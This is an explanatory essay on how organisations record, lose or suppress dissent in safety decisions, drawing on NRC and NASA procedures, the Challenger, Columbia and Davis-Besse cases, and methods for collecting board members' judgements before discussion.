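# Recording dissent in safety decisions, and what a missing dissent record shows

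## What a dissent record is and what a blank one can mean

A dissent record is a written objection to a decision, signed or anonymous, that an organisation keeps with the file of that decision. Space agencies, nuclear regulators, drug regulators and companies that release AI models all rely on small groups of experts to judge whether something is safe enough to go ahead, and sometimes a member disagrees with the rest of the group. Few files record such disagreement. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, use its formal procedures for disagreement about ten times a year or less, while the agency makes thousands of decisions, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Even if the agency made only two thousand decisions a year, about 199 in every 200 files would contain no dissent.

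A blank record is a decision file that contains no dissent. Nearly every file is blank, so a reader learns little from a blank one without knowing how the organisation collects objections, who may make them, and what happens to the paperwork afterwards.

The most immediate purpose of a dissent record is to inform the decision. An early guide, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, asked staff to raise concerns while the team was still deliberating, so that the decision-maker would understand all the views before deciding. A written objection also gives its author a claim to an answer. Under the procedure in NRC (2020), an objector can tick a box to request a written evaluation, and the official who prepares it must give enough detail for an independent reader to follow the reasoning. If the agency takes no action, the official records why. The NRC then keeps the form so that staff who meet the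 same problem years later can find the argument. An objection made only aloud may inform the decision and get an immediate answer, but it doesn't help people who were not there.

Recorded objections often fail to change the decision. In a paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff reported that they had considered an alternative view from a colleague who objected to part of it, the method for separating minor inspection findings from more serious ones. The Commission approved what appears to be the same package, including the new screening criteria, in a memorandum of 25 March 2026 (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026), so the objector seems not to have prevailed. But anyone who later doubts the criteria can start with the recorded objection.

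### Boards, votes and signatures

A review board is a group that examines a safety question and recommends or decides whether to proceed. The decision authority is the person or body that makes the final choice and accepts the risk. These can be the same people, as when a committee's vote is binding, but NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (2020) makes the chair of each senior council the sole decision authority. The other members advise if and when the chair chooses to ask them, so "the council approved it" can describe a decision made by the chair alone.

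Unanimity means that every member votes or signs the same way. Consensus, in the strict sense, depends on what members think, and means that none of them has a substantive objection. A substantive objection is a reasoned belief that the decision should be different, not just a preference for another wording or layout. A board can be unanimous without consensus whenever a member signs against their own judgement. It can also have consensus without unanimity, for instance when a member who has no objection abstains because of a conflict of interest.

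Standards bodies use "consensus" more loosely. The international definition in Electropedia's *consensus* (2013) requires general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", after a process that tries to take all views into account. A note adds that consensus need not imply unanimity. This is a sensible rule for a committee that eventually has to publish a standard, but it also lets the committee claim consensus when a member objected, failed to persuade the others and stopped pressing the point. The strict sense is more useful for judging a safety file, because an objection may still be right after the person who raised it gives up.

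A reviewer signs a concurrence to agree to a document before it goes out. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an employee who concurs agrees that the overall approach is appropriate and that, within the employee's area of responsibility, the technical content is accurate and the document fits the agency's policies. Ten signatures therefore don't show that ten people checked the whole document. A reviewer who refuses to sign and gives written reasons is recording a non-concurrence.

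What a dissent record can show also depends on the choices reviewers are given. At the last stage of review for its internal directives, the US Department of Energy (DOE) asks reviewers either to concur with the text as written or to non-concur and explain why, and it accepts no further comments. A reviewer with a moderate doubt has to choose one or the other, and if they concur, the record looks the same as if they had no doubt. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) offers "affirmative, with comment" as well as a plain yes, a no with reasons and an abstention, and it asks for evidence of any changed vote to be kept. Its files can therefore show that someone voted yes with reservations.

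NASA explicitly gives team members three options: they may agree with a decision, disagree but be willing to support it fully, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. This procedure, called Dissenting Opinion until 2020, sends a recorded disagreement to higher management. It is for disagreements important enough to need a higher manager's decision, and NASA starts it only when the individual specifically asks for the dissent to go on record. Someone who chooses the second option therefore need not leave any written record of their objection. This is hard to reconcile with NASA's training slides, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*, which make everyone responsible for bringing forward "any substantive dissent".

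### Where disagreement can go

A member who disagrees with a decision can object while it is still open, appeal after it is made, or take the matter outside the organisation, which is whistleblowing. Each leaves traces in a different place, so a blank decision file doesn't show whether anyone appealed or went outside the organisation.

The NRC has all three. Non-concurrence applies to a document still under review. Once the agency has adopted a position, an employee can contest it through a differing professional opinion (DPO), which goes to a panel of colleagues who know the subject. An employee whose non-concurrence failed may raise the same point as a DPO. Contractors may file a DPO but not a non-concurrence, so a contractor's objection during the review will not be recorded through the non-concurrence process. NRC (2023) states that using or declining the DPO process does not affect an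 employee's separate right to take safety concerns to the agency's Inspector General, the federal Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

Formal channels also differ in what they oblige managers to do. *Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a review of six US agencies for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, separates channels that report dissent from channels that resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel mainly makes sure that leaders hear views the bureaucracy might filter out, and it places few duties on them to investigate. The NRC and NASA procedures are meant to produce a decision on the disputed point.

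Taking a disagreement outside the organization carries more risk. US whistleblower law does not always cover disagreement over policy. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach point to rulings that require the employee to show that the policy's impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people". An engineer who thinks a safety margin is somewhat too thin could struggle to meet that test if competent colleagues think the margin is adequate.

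Some people still dissent publicly. Flying (2025) reported that in July 2025 more than 280 current and former NASA employees addressed a letter of dissent to the agency's interim administrator, warning of "dire" consequences from changes the White House had dictated. The letter dealt with agency-wide policy, so it is unlikely to appear in the file of a single design review.

### Why a record may be blank

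At least seven histories end in the same empty page. The examples are invented.

- Nobody objected. Six engineers check a new valve, each finds it sound, and all six sign.
- The group resolved an objection. A reviewer thinks a test sample too small, the team doubles it, and she signs.
- Somebody voiced an objection and nobody wrote it down. A toxicologist disputes a dose for ten minutes, and the minutes read "discussion followed".
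- Nobody asked. The chair reads out the recommendation, thanks the board and turns to the next item.
- The objector feared the cost. An analyst whose contract is up for renewal in March keeps his doubts about a sensor to himself.
- The objector was not in the room. The only specialist in seals is away on another project and hears of the approval a week later.
- Somebody edited or lost the record. A clerk shortens the minutes for publication, cuts the paragraph of objection, and later deletes the long version.

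Most readers assume the first history. The second is nearly as reassuring about the decision, but later readers won't know why the sample doubled. In the other five, an objection remains unresolved.

A document can show no dissent even when staff disagreed openly and everyone followed the rules. Under the NRC's 2020 procedure, if an objector later concurs, the official copy of the document must carry no indication of the earlier non-concurrence. The agency keeps the non-concurrence form as a separate record, normally packaged with the document, but a reader who has only the document cannot tell whether an objection was resolved or never made. An employee who disagrees may also ask to be removed from the list of signatories. Staff then remove the employee's signature block from the official copy, and the agency does not count the request as a non-concurrence. The supervisor must tell the remaining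 signatories about the disagreement before the document goes out, so the people deciding should know about it, but there is no non-concurrence form from which anyone else could learn of it.

A dissent record can also be blank for the ordinary reason that the people who disagreed were not in the room. NASA limits attendance at its senior councils to members and invited guests. Or the record may be blank because nobody asked for dissent. *Dissenting Opinions* (2016), a NASA safety message, acknowledges mishaps in which people had "technically sound differing views that were never heard by decision-makers". It tells project managers to actively seek dissent, which implies that waiting for it is not enough.

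Fear is harder to measure, because low use of a channel can have two opposite explanations. Many of the employees in the review by Van Schooten and Schwellenbach called the channels a waste of time or feared retaliation for using them. Some former senior officials told the two reviewers that staff may seldom need the form because they feel comfortable disagreeing informally. Either explanation could account for the NRC's ten or so cases a year. The agency normally requires informal discussion before a non-concurrence, which would keep the count low whether or not staff were afraid. The testimony does establish that fear silences some people. Surveys and audits are needed to find out how many it silences and how far private disagreement exceeds recorded disagreement.

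### Self-censorship and pluralistic ignorance

People self-censor when they have an objection and could voice it but don't. The reason may be fear of punishment, but it can as easily be loyalty, fatigue, deference to a specialist or a belief that speaking would change nothing. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review, cited by Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, which described staff who "saw issues but did not respond" in the run-up to the financial crisis and were afraid to contradict others, especially superiors. Four years later, only a third of Federal Reserve employees surveyed thought it was safe to speak up and challenge things.

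In pluralistic ignorance, each member of a group privately doubts a decision but stays silent, and takes the others' silence for agreement. Suppose that all five members of a board think a launch date is too early. The first sees her colleagues saying nothing and concludes that four competent people are satisfied. She wonders whether she has missed something, so she says nothing either. The other four reason the same way, and the board unanimously approves a date that every member thinks is too early.

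The two conditions often occur together, but a remedy for one may do little for the other. An analyst who keeps quiet for fear of his manager, and who correctly believes that everyone else is content, is censoring himself but is not mistaken about the group. Protection from reprisal might get him to speak. It would do much less for the five board members, who are misinformed about one another's views and may not fear reprisal at all. They need to find out what the others think before they start to take silence for agreement.

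### From a blank record to consensus, and from consensus to safety

People who cite a blank dissent record as evidence that a decision was safe are making two inferences, usually without separating them. They infer that the members agreed because no dissent was recorded, and that the decision was safe because the members agreed. Either inference can be wrong even if the other is sound.

How strongly a blank record suggests consensus depends on the recording rate, r, which is the share of substantive objections that reach the official record. If r is close to 1, an objection would almost certainly have been recorded, so a blank file is good evidence that there was none. If r is 0.2, four in five objections go unrecorded. The rate depends on each body's habits and may vary within one body, since an engineer who will readily dispute a calculation may hesitate to dispute a launch date that the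 director has already announced. A decision made where r is low may still be sound, because the silent doubters may be wrong. Recorded dissent is weak evidence of danger for the same reason. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues staff raise through its channels "are not all that safety significant".

Even when every objection is recorded, a group can sincerely agree that something is safe and be wrong. The usual cause is a common influence, meaning anything that moves several members the same way, such as a shared briefing, a shared employer or a view the chair has already stated. Suppose five reviewers all rely on one contractor's summary, in which a typist has entered a test temperature of 14°C as 4°C. All five conclude that the seal holds in the cold. None of them is afraid to object, the chair asks each in turn, and the secretary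 writes down every word, but there is still no dissent to record. Their five approvals are scarcely stronger evidence of safety than one would be. A better form for recording objections would not have exposed the error, though a sixth reviewer with the raw test data might have.

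## How objections were lost before Challenger, Columbia and Davis-Besse

Engineers objected before the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and before the owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of its reactor in 2002. The decision papers showed little sign of these objections. The people who could have stopped Challenger's launch or ordered a closer look at Columbia's wing never received the objections in a usable form. At Davis-Besse, senior officials knew what their staff thought but wrote little about why they decided otherwise. Investigators later questioned the participants and collected their notes and emails, so readers can trace each objection to the point where it disappeared.

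### The Challenger file before the last night

NASA approved a shuttle launch through a chain of reviews, numbered from Level IV at the bottom to Level I at the top. Contractors certified their own hardware in writing at Level IV. NASA's project managers reviewed the certifications at Level III and passed them to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager at Level II. Jesse Moore, the associate administrator for space flight, chaired the final review at Level I. Morton Thiokol, a company with a plant in Utah, built the solid rocket boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. If a joint leaked, burning gas could cut through the casing.

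The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that NASA's senior managers had been poorly informed about the O-rings since long before the final argument over them. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. In July 1985, after a flight came back with a damaged secondary seal, the agency imposed a launch constraint, which should hold up flights until someone resolves the problem or waives the constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew that the constraint existed.

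The managers who approved Challenger's launch could not have learned about the O-ring problem from the paperwork. Joe Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, certified the boosters on 9 January 1986 without mentioning the O-rings, and investigators found no mention of the problem in the several inches of paper that the readiness reviews produced. Aldrich later discovered one reason for the omission. Project managers had to log every anomaly and report it to his office, but the booster project had stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly once staff came to expect it, so they no longer had to report it.

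### The teleconference and the fax

On 27 January NASA postponed the launch because of crosswinds and asked everyone involved whether they saw any obstacle to trying again the next morning. Nobody mentioned the boosters. Thiokol's engineers in Utah then heard that the overnight temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F (−8°C), and by 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they were recommending a delay to NASA by telephone.

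Two Marshall managers understood that call differently. Judson Lovingood heard a recommendation to delay and suggested warning Aldrich, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard Thiokol raising questions that needed more study. Reinartz confirmed to the Rogers Commission that it was his decision not to take the matter to Level II.

A second call began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol faxed its charts to the other sites. On the coldest launch so far, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at about 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had blown past the primary seals and left soot in the grease behind them. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist who had inspected that hardware, argued that colder rubber would be harder and slower to fill the gap when the joint flexed at ignition. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. The engineers expected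 the seals to be at 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, presented the final chart, which put the objection in writing and recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F.

NASA's managers challenged the temperature limit, arguing that another flight had suffered the same kind of leak at 75°F, so temperature couldn't be the whole explanation. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but when they asked him to quantify his concern, he said he had no more data. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Kilminster, who had backed the engineers when asked for his own view, then requested five minutes off the line.

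The private caucus lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly recalled in *Telecon Meeting* that Jerry Mason, Thiokol's general manager, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when the managers did not respond. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Mason and Lund, agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers.

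The executives did have a technical argument. Mason told the investigators that in Thiokol's tests, O-rings with large pieces cut out of them still sealed, which suggested a wide margin over the erosion on earlier flights. But Boisjoly was mainly worried about timing that evening, and a test of how much damage a seal can survive does not show whether a cold one will close soon enough. Lund gave a more revealing explanation for changing his mind. He said he was used to proving to Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night he found himself trying to prove that they would fail and couldn't do it.

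When the call resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Hardy took the silence to mean that nobody dissented. He and his colleagues in Alabama had not heard the caucus because every site had muted its line. Hardy testified that he would not have recommended the flight if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

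Fear may have had little to do with the silence. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he had already had his say, and that managers were entitled to hear an engineer and then decide. Answering Reinartz would also have meant contradicting his own company's executives in front of their largest customer at the end of a long evening. An engineer who thinks the matter is closed can leave such a question unanswered and still object to the decision.

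Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Florida launch site, kept arguing about the seals with Mulloy and Reinartz, but off the open line, during the caucus and after the call. In his one notable remark to the whole group, he asked Thiokol to consider that the cold would affect the primary seal much more than the secondary one. By his own account, he wanted this evaluated before anyone settled on a temperature, but Hardy and Mulloy understood him to be offering a reason to launch.

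Hardy asked Thiokol to put the new recommendation in writing. In *Notes from January 27, 1986*, McDonald (1986) recorded that he had refused to sign it, so it had to come from Utah. Thiokol sent a single page signed by Kilminster, *MTI Assessment of temperature concern on SRM-25 (51-L) launch* (Kilminster, 1986).

The page acknowledged that the O-rings would be 20°F colder than on the previous coldest flight, that colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and that more gas might get past the primary seal. It then called the temperature data inconclusive, cited a threefold margin on erosion and the secondary seal as a backup, and recommended launching on 28 January. It left out the 53°F limit and gave no other minimum temperature, which surprised McDonald when he read it at the fax machine. It also didn't mention that Thiokol's engineers had recommended against launching two hours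 before, that at least two of them still did, or that four executives had made the decision without them. The page presented some of its reasoning as an "engineering assessment", which Boisjoly called a lie because the engineers had made no such assessment during the caucus.

This page replaced Lund's chart as Thiokol's official position, which removed the objection from the record. A reader of the fax would learn that cold slowed the seals, but not that anyone considered this a reason to wait. Boisjoly wrote in his own notebook, which no launch official would read, that he disagreed with parts of Kilminster's summary and hoped the launch would not end in catastrophe.

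### Who never heard

Late that night Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich, the programme manager, to tell him that rough seas were forcing back the ships sent to recover the boosters. McDonald estimated that the parachutes and other hardware at risk were worth about $1 million. They also discussed ice on the launch pad, but Mulloy did not mention the O-rings or the danger they posed to the shuttle. He explained that the launch commit criteria, a list drawn up in advance of conditions that can delay a launch, included weather in the recovery area but not the temperature of the joints. He also regarded the seals as a Level III issue that Level III had resolved.

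At about 5 a.m. Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that the two organisations had settled the matter. They showed him the fax. Lucas later said he had understood the position to be unanimous. He was not in the chain that decided on launches, and he did not pass on what he had heard.

Moore, Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would have held the launch if he had known. That is easier to say after a disaster, and Hardy, who did hear the engineers' case, still accepted the reversal. But Thomas and the others never had the chance to weigh the objections. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing its crew of seven.

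### Did anyone break the rules?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. Much of the public took this to mean that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule.

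The sociologist Diane Vaughan began her research with the same belief and was looking for a case of organisational misconduct. She checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and, thirteen months into the project, found that the managers had followed the rules (Vaughan 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). She had to discard her hypothesis, and came to see the launch as a mistake made by people who were doing their jobs as their organisation expected.

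Vaughan's explanation is the normalisation of deviance. Each time a booster returned with unexpected damage, the engineers and managers responsible analysed it, found a reason to consider it acceptable and used that judgement as the starting point for the next flight. Vaughan points out in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) that the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had recommended the earlier launches. In NASA's engineering culture, a launch decision also had to be supported by numbers, and managers were used to setting aside observations, such as Boisjoly's photographs of soot, unless data backed them up.

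Vaughan used transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and nearly 60 per cent of the people interviewed had never testified before the Commission. She reports that some engineers favoured launching, and that the Commission called only those who opposed it. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke up for the launch during the caucus, but he acknowledged that some colleagues had since said they would support the decision. Both accounts can be true. If they are, the engineers who stayed quiet included some who agreed with the managers, and an observer could not have told them from the doubters.

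One of her arguments is weaker. She reasons that managers who thought the morning launch unsafe could have waited until the afternoon, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. But McDonald proposed that during the caucus, and the NASA managers told him they had considered it and ruled it out because of weather or poor visibility at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic, so waiting might well have meant not launching that day.

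The dispute over the rules matters most for choosing a remedy. If Marshall's managers broke the rules, NASA needed to enforce them. If Vaughan is right, enforcement would have changed little, because the rules allowed managers to pass on a contested recommendation as if everyone had agreed to it. Aldrich thought the system had failed, but his testimony supports Vaughan on this point. He said the rules required managers to report critical problems to Level II, and he assumed that Marshall had not thought this problem serious enough to report. The people whose judgement the engineers disputed therefore also decided whether anyone else would hear of the dispute.

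### Columbia and the missing photographs

About 82 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing near its front edge, where carbon panels protect the structure from the heat of re-entry. The foam was 21 to 27 inches long and was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle, according to a NASA (2013) case study based on the accident board's report. Analysts missed the strike when they first reviewed the launch video but spotted it the next morning, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*. The launch images could not show how badly the wing was damaged. If NASA had asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes, they might have shown the extent of the damage.

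Foam loss had a history much like that of the O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* recounts that the shuttle's designers at first considered it dangerous, because parts of the heat shield were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. Shuttles kept landing even though their tanks shed pieces of foam as large as a briefcase, and by 2003 managers were used to treating foam damage as something to repair between flights.

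Several engineers wanted satellite images of Columbia during its flight. Wald and Schwartz (2003), in *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication*, used emails released under the Freedom of Information Act to trace three requests for images. They thought none of these requests had reached Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, the group that ran the flight. NASA officially withdrew one informal request, and a senior official at headquarters declined an outside agency's offer of help. But Ham had heard that somebody wanted images. She asked managers whether anyone had a formal requirement for them, but the group she asked did not include the engineers who wanted them. She could not find anyone with a requirement and stopped the request.

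One of them was Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the analysis of the foam strike. Four days into the flight he emailed to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the left wing, and he got no answer, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. After he learned that NASA would not seek outside images, he drafted a much stronger message. *Email message shows shuttle engineer's concern* (2003) quotes him calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible". He argued that he and his colleagues had too little information to rule out a danger to the flight, and cited NASA's own posters urging staff to speak up if something was not safe. He never sent the draft, which was the clearest objection anyone wrote during the flight. NASA published it two months after the accident, in a collection of emails and other documents.

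Columbia's managers seem to have decided that the foam strike was harmless before they had the analysis. A week after launch, while engineers were still assessing the strike, mission control emailed the shuttle's commander about it so that a reporter's question would not surprise him. The email called the strike "not even worth mentioning", Spaceflight Now reported. The next day, 24 January, the mission management team heard an oral summary of the assessment, which concluded that the foam did not threaten the safety of the flight. The team gave little attention to the engineers' uncertainty about the size and location of the damage.

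Rocha's objection was lost twice, first when the request for photographs was cancelled. Engineers had expressed their doubt about the wing through that request, and a manager could turn it down as an unsupported request for a service without ruling on the doubt. The objection was lost again in the oral summary, which gave the team a conclusion but left out the disagreement. The engineers also faced a version of Lund's problem, because they needed pictures to show that the damage might be serious, and managers wanted evidence of serious damage before they would ask for pictures.

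Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed, among other things, organisational barriers that had "stifled professional differences of opinion", and NASA later rewrote its rules on dissent. It is unknown whether photographs would have saved the crew, according to Furniss's report of the board chairman's testimony to Congress. Rocha's case for taking them held even if a rescue was uncertain, because the team was making a decision about a wing it had not seen.

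### The Davis-Besse shutdown order

Nobody was hurt at Davis-Besse, but it belongs with the shuttles because staff at the regulator, the NRC, had doubts and got as far as preparing a legal order. Control rods pass through nozzles in the steel lid of the plant's reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, cooling water containing boric acid can leak out and corrode the steel. In August 2001 the NRC issued a bulletin asking plants at risk of such cracks to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. By late autumn only Davis-Besse and one other plant had not done so, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the end of March.

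NRC staff prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but the agency never issued it. Instead, it agreed to let FirstEnergy run the plant until 16 February 2002, about six weeks past the date in the bulletin. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer with the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Ideastream that senior regulators had overridden the safety concerns of their own engineers. Brian Sheron, an NRC official, replied that the bulletin was a request, not a regulatory requirement. That is a fair answer to a charge that FirstEnergy broke a rule, but it doesn't explain why the NRC dropped an order that would have made the date binding.

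On 7 March, during the shutdown, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the lid (GAO, 2004). The acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel, and only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the reactor's pressurised water. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, argued that the inspection had vindicated the staff. It had vindicated them about the cracks and leaks, but the cavity surprised almost everyone. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leakage and corrosion at the plant but had not recognised their importance or fully communicated them, so some of the most useful evidence never became part of anyone's objection.

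The official reviews disagreed about why the agency had waited. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal investigator, reported in December 2002 that staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, according to the trade magazine ENR. The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant, which was close to the burden of proof Lund had felt in 1986. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the agency's five commissioners unanimously considered one of the report's five findings partly correct and the rest "unjustified, unfair, and misleading".

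A better record might have settled whether cost or safety decided the shutdown date. GAO found that the NRC had no guidance written for deciding whether a plant should shut down, so its staff borrowed guidance meant for changes to a plant's licence. They did not always follow it, and they generally did not document how they had applied it. GAO also judged that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low. The NRC disputed the tone of this review too, objecting that a draft did not give a balanced picture of its actions (NRC, 2004). Without a better record, later readers have to rely on what officials told investigators after the discovery of the cavity had embarrassed them.

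At Davis-Besse, the objection dropped out of the official record when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shelved its draft order. The draft survived, so critics could cite it within a year. But an unissued order is a poor way to preserve a disagreement, because it is the agency's own document, it does not show which staff still supported it after their managers changed course, and nobody has to answer it. If an engineer had filed the same reasoning as a differing professional opinion, the agency would have had to reply to that engineer.

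### The selection problem

The three cases are good evidence of how organisations lose objections but very poor evidence of how often objectors are right. They are famous because something went badly wrong, which gave investigators the power and motive to search notebooks, telephone records and unsent emails for a warning. Investigators found one in each case, but they do not search the files of flights that landed safely.

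A hypothetical example shows why studying only disasters can't establish whether objections predict danger. Suppose that two agencies each make 1,000 risky decisions, three of which end in disaster, and that investigators in both agencies find that managers had overruled an objection before two of the three disasters. In the first agency, managers had overruled objections to 100 of the 1,000 decisions. Of those contested decisions, 2 per cent ended in disaster, compared with about 0.1 per cent of the other 900. An objection there is a serious warning, even though 98 of the 100 contested decisions did not end in disaster. In the second agency, people had objected to 700 decisions. About 0.3 per cent of those ended in disaster, as did about 0.3 per cent of the 300 uncontested decisions. Objections there don't help predict disaster, but investigators couldn't discover this without also examining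 the decisions that turned out safely.

Several of the Challenger warnings would have been forgotten if they had stood alone. The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned* recounts that Boisjoly wrote a memo six months before the accident predicting a catastrophe if Thiokol did not fix the seals. Shuttles kept flying and returning, including on all six flights for which Mulloy waived the launch constraint. At Christmas 1985, anyone judging by the flights so far would have favored Mulloy's judgment over Boisjoly's.

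A second contractor, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried on the morning of the launch that ice from the launch tower might strike the heat shield. The president of Rockwell's Space Transportation Systems Division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that the company considered the launch unsafe. They told the mission management team that they could not assure the launch was safe, and Aldrich did not take this as a recommendation to stop. The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous and the decision to launch in those conditions questionable, but it determined that ice had not caused the accident. Few accounts of Challenger dwell on the ice. If ice had destroyed the shuttle and the seals had held, Rockwell's objection would be the one people remember, and Boisjoly's charts might get little attention.

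The failure of the joint only partly vindicated Boisjoly. During the hearings, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to him that five of the joints had not failed. If Boisjoly had claimed that cold would make every seal leak, he would have been wrong about five of the six. He claimed only that the cold took the seals outside the range where anyone had reason to trust them, which would have been just as true if the sixth had held and Challenger had landed a week later.

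Objections that succeed are missing from the sample too. If NASA had waited for warmer weather and Challenger had flown safely, nobody could have shown whether the engineers had saved seven lives or delayed the launch a day unnecessarily. There is the same doubt about the Starliner capsule, which landed safely in 2024 after NASA had decided to bring it back without its crew. To estimate how often dissenters are right, someone would have to collect objections before the outcomes are known, from ordinary decisions as well as notorious ones, and then follow all of them.

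## Collecting each member's judgement before the group converges

On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's executives had already announced that they supported the launch when Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. If he had asked everyone on the call for a written recommendation two hours earlier, before the argument started, he would have had at least Roger Boisjoly's and Arnold Thompson's objections on paper, whatever the executives later decided.

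Every way of finding out what a board thinks has a drawback. The chair has to decide whom to ask, how to word the question, whether to collect answers on paper, who may see them, what order people vote in, and when to reveal the chair's own opinion.

### Whom to ask, and how to word the question

Thiokol's executives left the engineers who knew the seals best out of the final decision. A group can correct this by asking everyone whose work the decision depends on, including contractors and junior staff, plus someone who has not relied on the same briefing as the rest. Asking more people takes longer and brings in some who know little about the disputed part. They should be able to answer "I have no view on the seals", so that nobody later counts them as having approved.

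Meetings at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provide some evidence on who should sit on a board. The FDA convenes advisory committees of outside experts for its hardest decisions on drugs and medical devices, and publishes transcripts of their meetings. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, an analysis of 563 of these meetings between 1999 and 2016, found that discussions were broader when the members came from more professions. They were also broader when members had sat together before, perhaps because people share half-formed doubts more readily with colleagues they know. This is a reason not to replace a board's members too often. Committees whose members had larger financial conflicts of interest also had broader discussions, probably because the FDA makes exceptions for people with rare expertise. A board that excludes everyone with a conflict may lose knowledge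 it needs, though it could hear from such people without giving them a vote.

When a chair asks "Any objections?", silence counts as agreement, and an objector has to interrupt a meeting that is about to end. If the chair instead says "Give your strongest reason not to proceed", everyone has to give a reason, so nobody stands out for having one. But members will then offer reasons they don't find convincing, and a file with seven reasons against a launch doesn't show whether anyone opposed it. The chair can fix this by also asking "Is that reason strong enough that you would decide differently?" and treating a yes as a substantive objection.

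The FDA transcripts provide weak evidence that the wording of a question affects votes. Some questions were worded positively ("Has the safety of the product been adequately demonstrated?") and others negatively ("Does this application raise concerns about safety?"). After adjustment for other differences, the odds of a unanimous vote were about two and a half times as high for positively worded questions. However, the result narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and FDA staff may have worded questions differently for products they already doubted.

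A chair can also discourage criticism by accident. People who run brainstorming sessions usually tell participants not to criticise ideas. The Berkeley psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her co-authors pointed out that researchers had never examined this rule, although other studies had found that debate and dissent stimulate original thinking. Even if the rule helps a group generate ideas, it is a bad rule for a meeting held to find flaws in an idea.

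### Writing before talking

Suppose the chair sends members the question a day before the meeting. Each member writes down whether to proceed, how likely a serious failure is, the best reason against going ahead, and what evidence would change their mind. The secretary collects the sheets before anyone sees another member's.

When the chair reads out the sheets, members who share a doubt find out that they are not alone, which removes the main cause of pluralistic ignorance. The sheets also record each member's initial view, so a later reader who knows that three members began opposed and ended in favour can ask what changed their minds.

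First judgements are less informed than later ones because members have not yet heard from colleagues in other fields, as when a toxicologist has not yet heard from the statistician. Some people also become less willing to change their view once they have written it down. The chair can reduce both problems by calling the first answers provisional, asking the same questions again after the discussion and keeping both sets of answers. Organisations that expect lawsuits may dislike keeping a record of early doubts, and members who expect lawyers to read their answers may write less. Written answers also do not protect against a common influence on members before they write, such as an error in a shared briefing.

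### Private and open ballots

A private ballot protects members from being punished for their votes, but it also prevents anyone from asking them to explain. The decision authority may learn that two of nine members object and never find out why. A member can also vote to please a friend or a former employer without having to defend the choice. Open voting makes members answerable for their advice but exposes them to retaliation from anyone who dislikes it.

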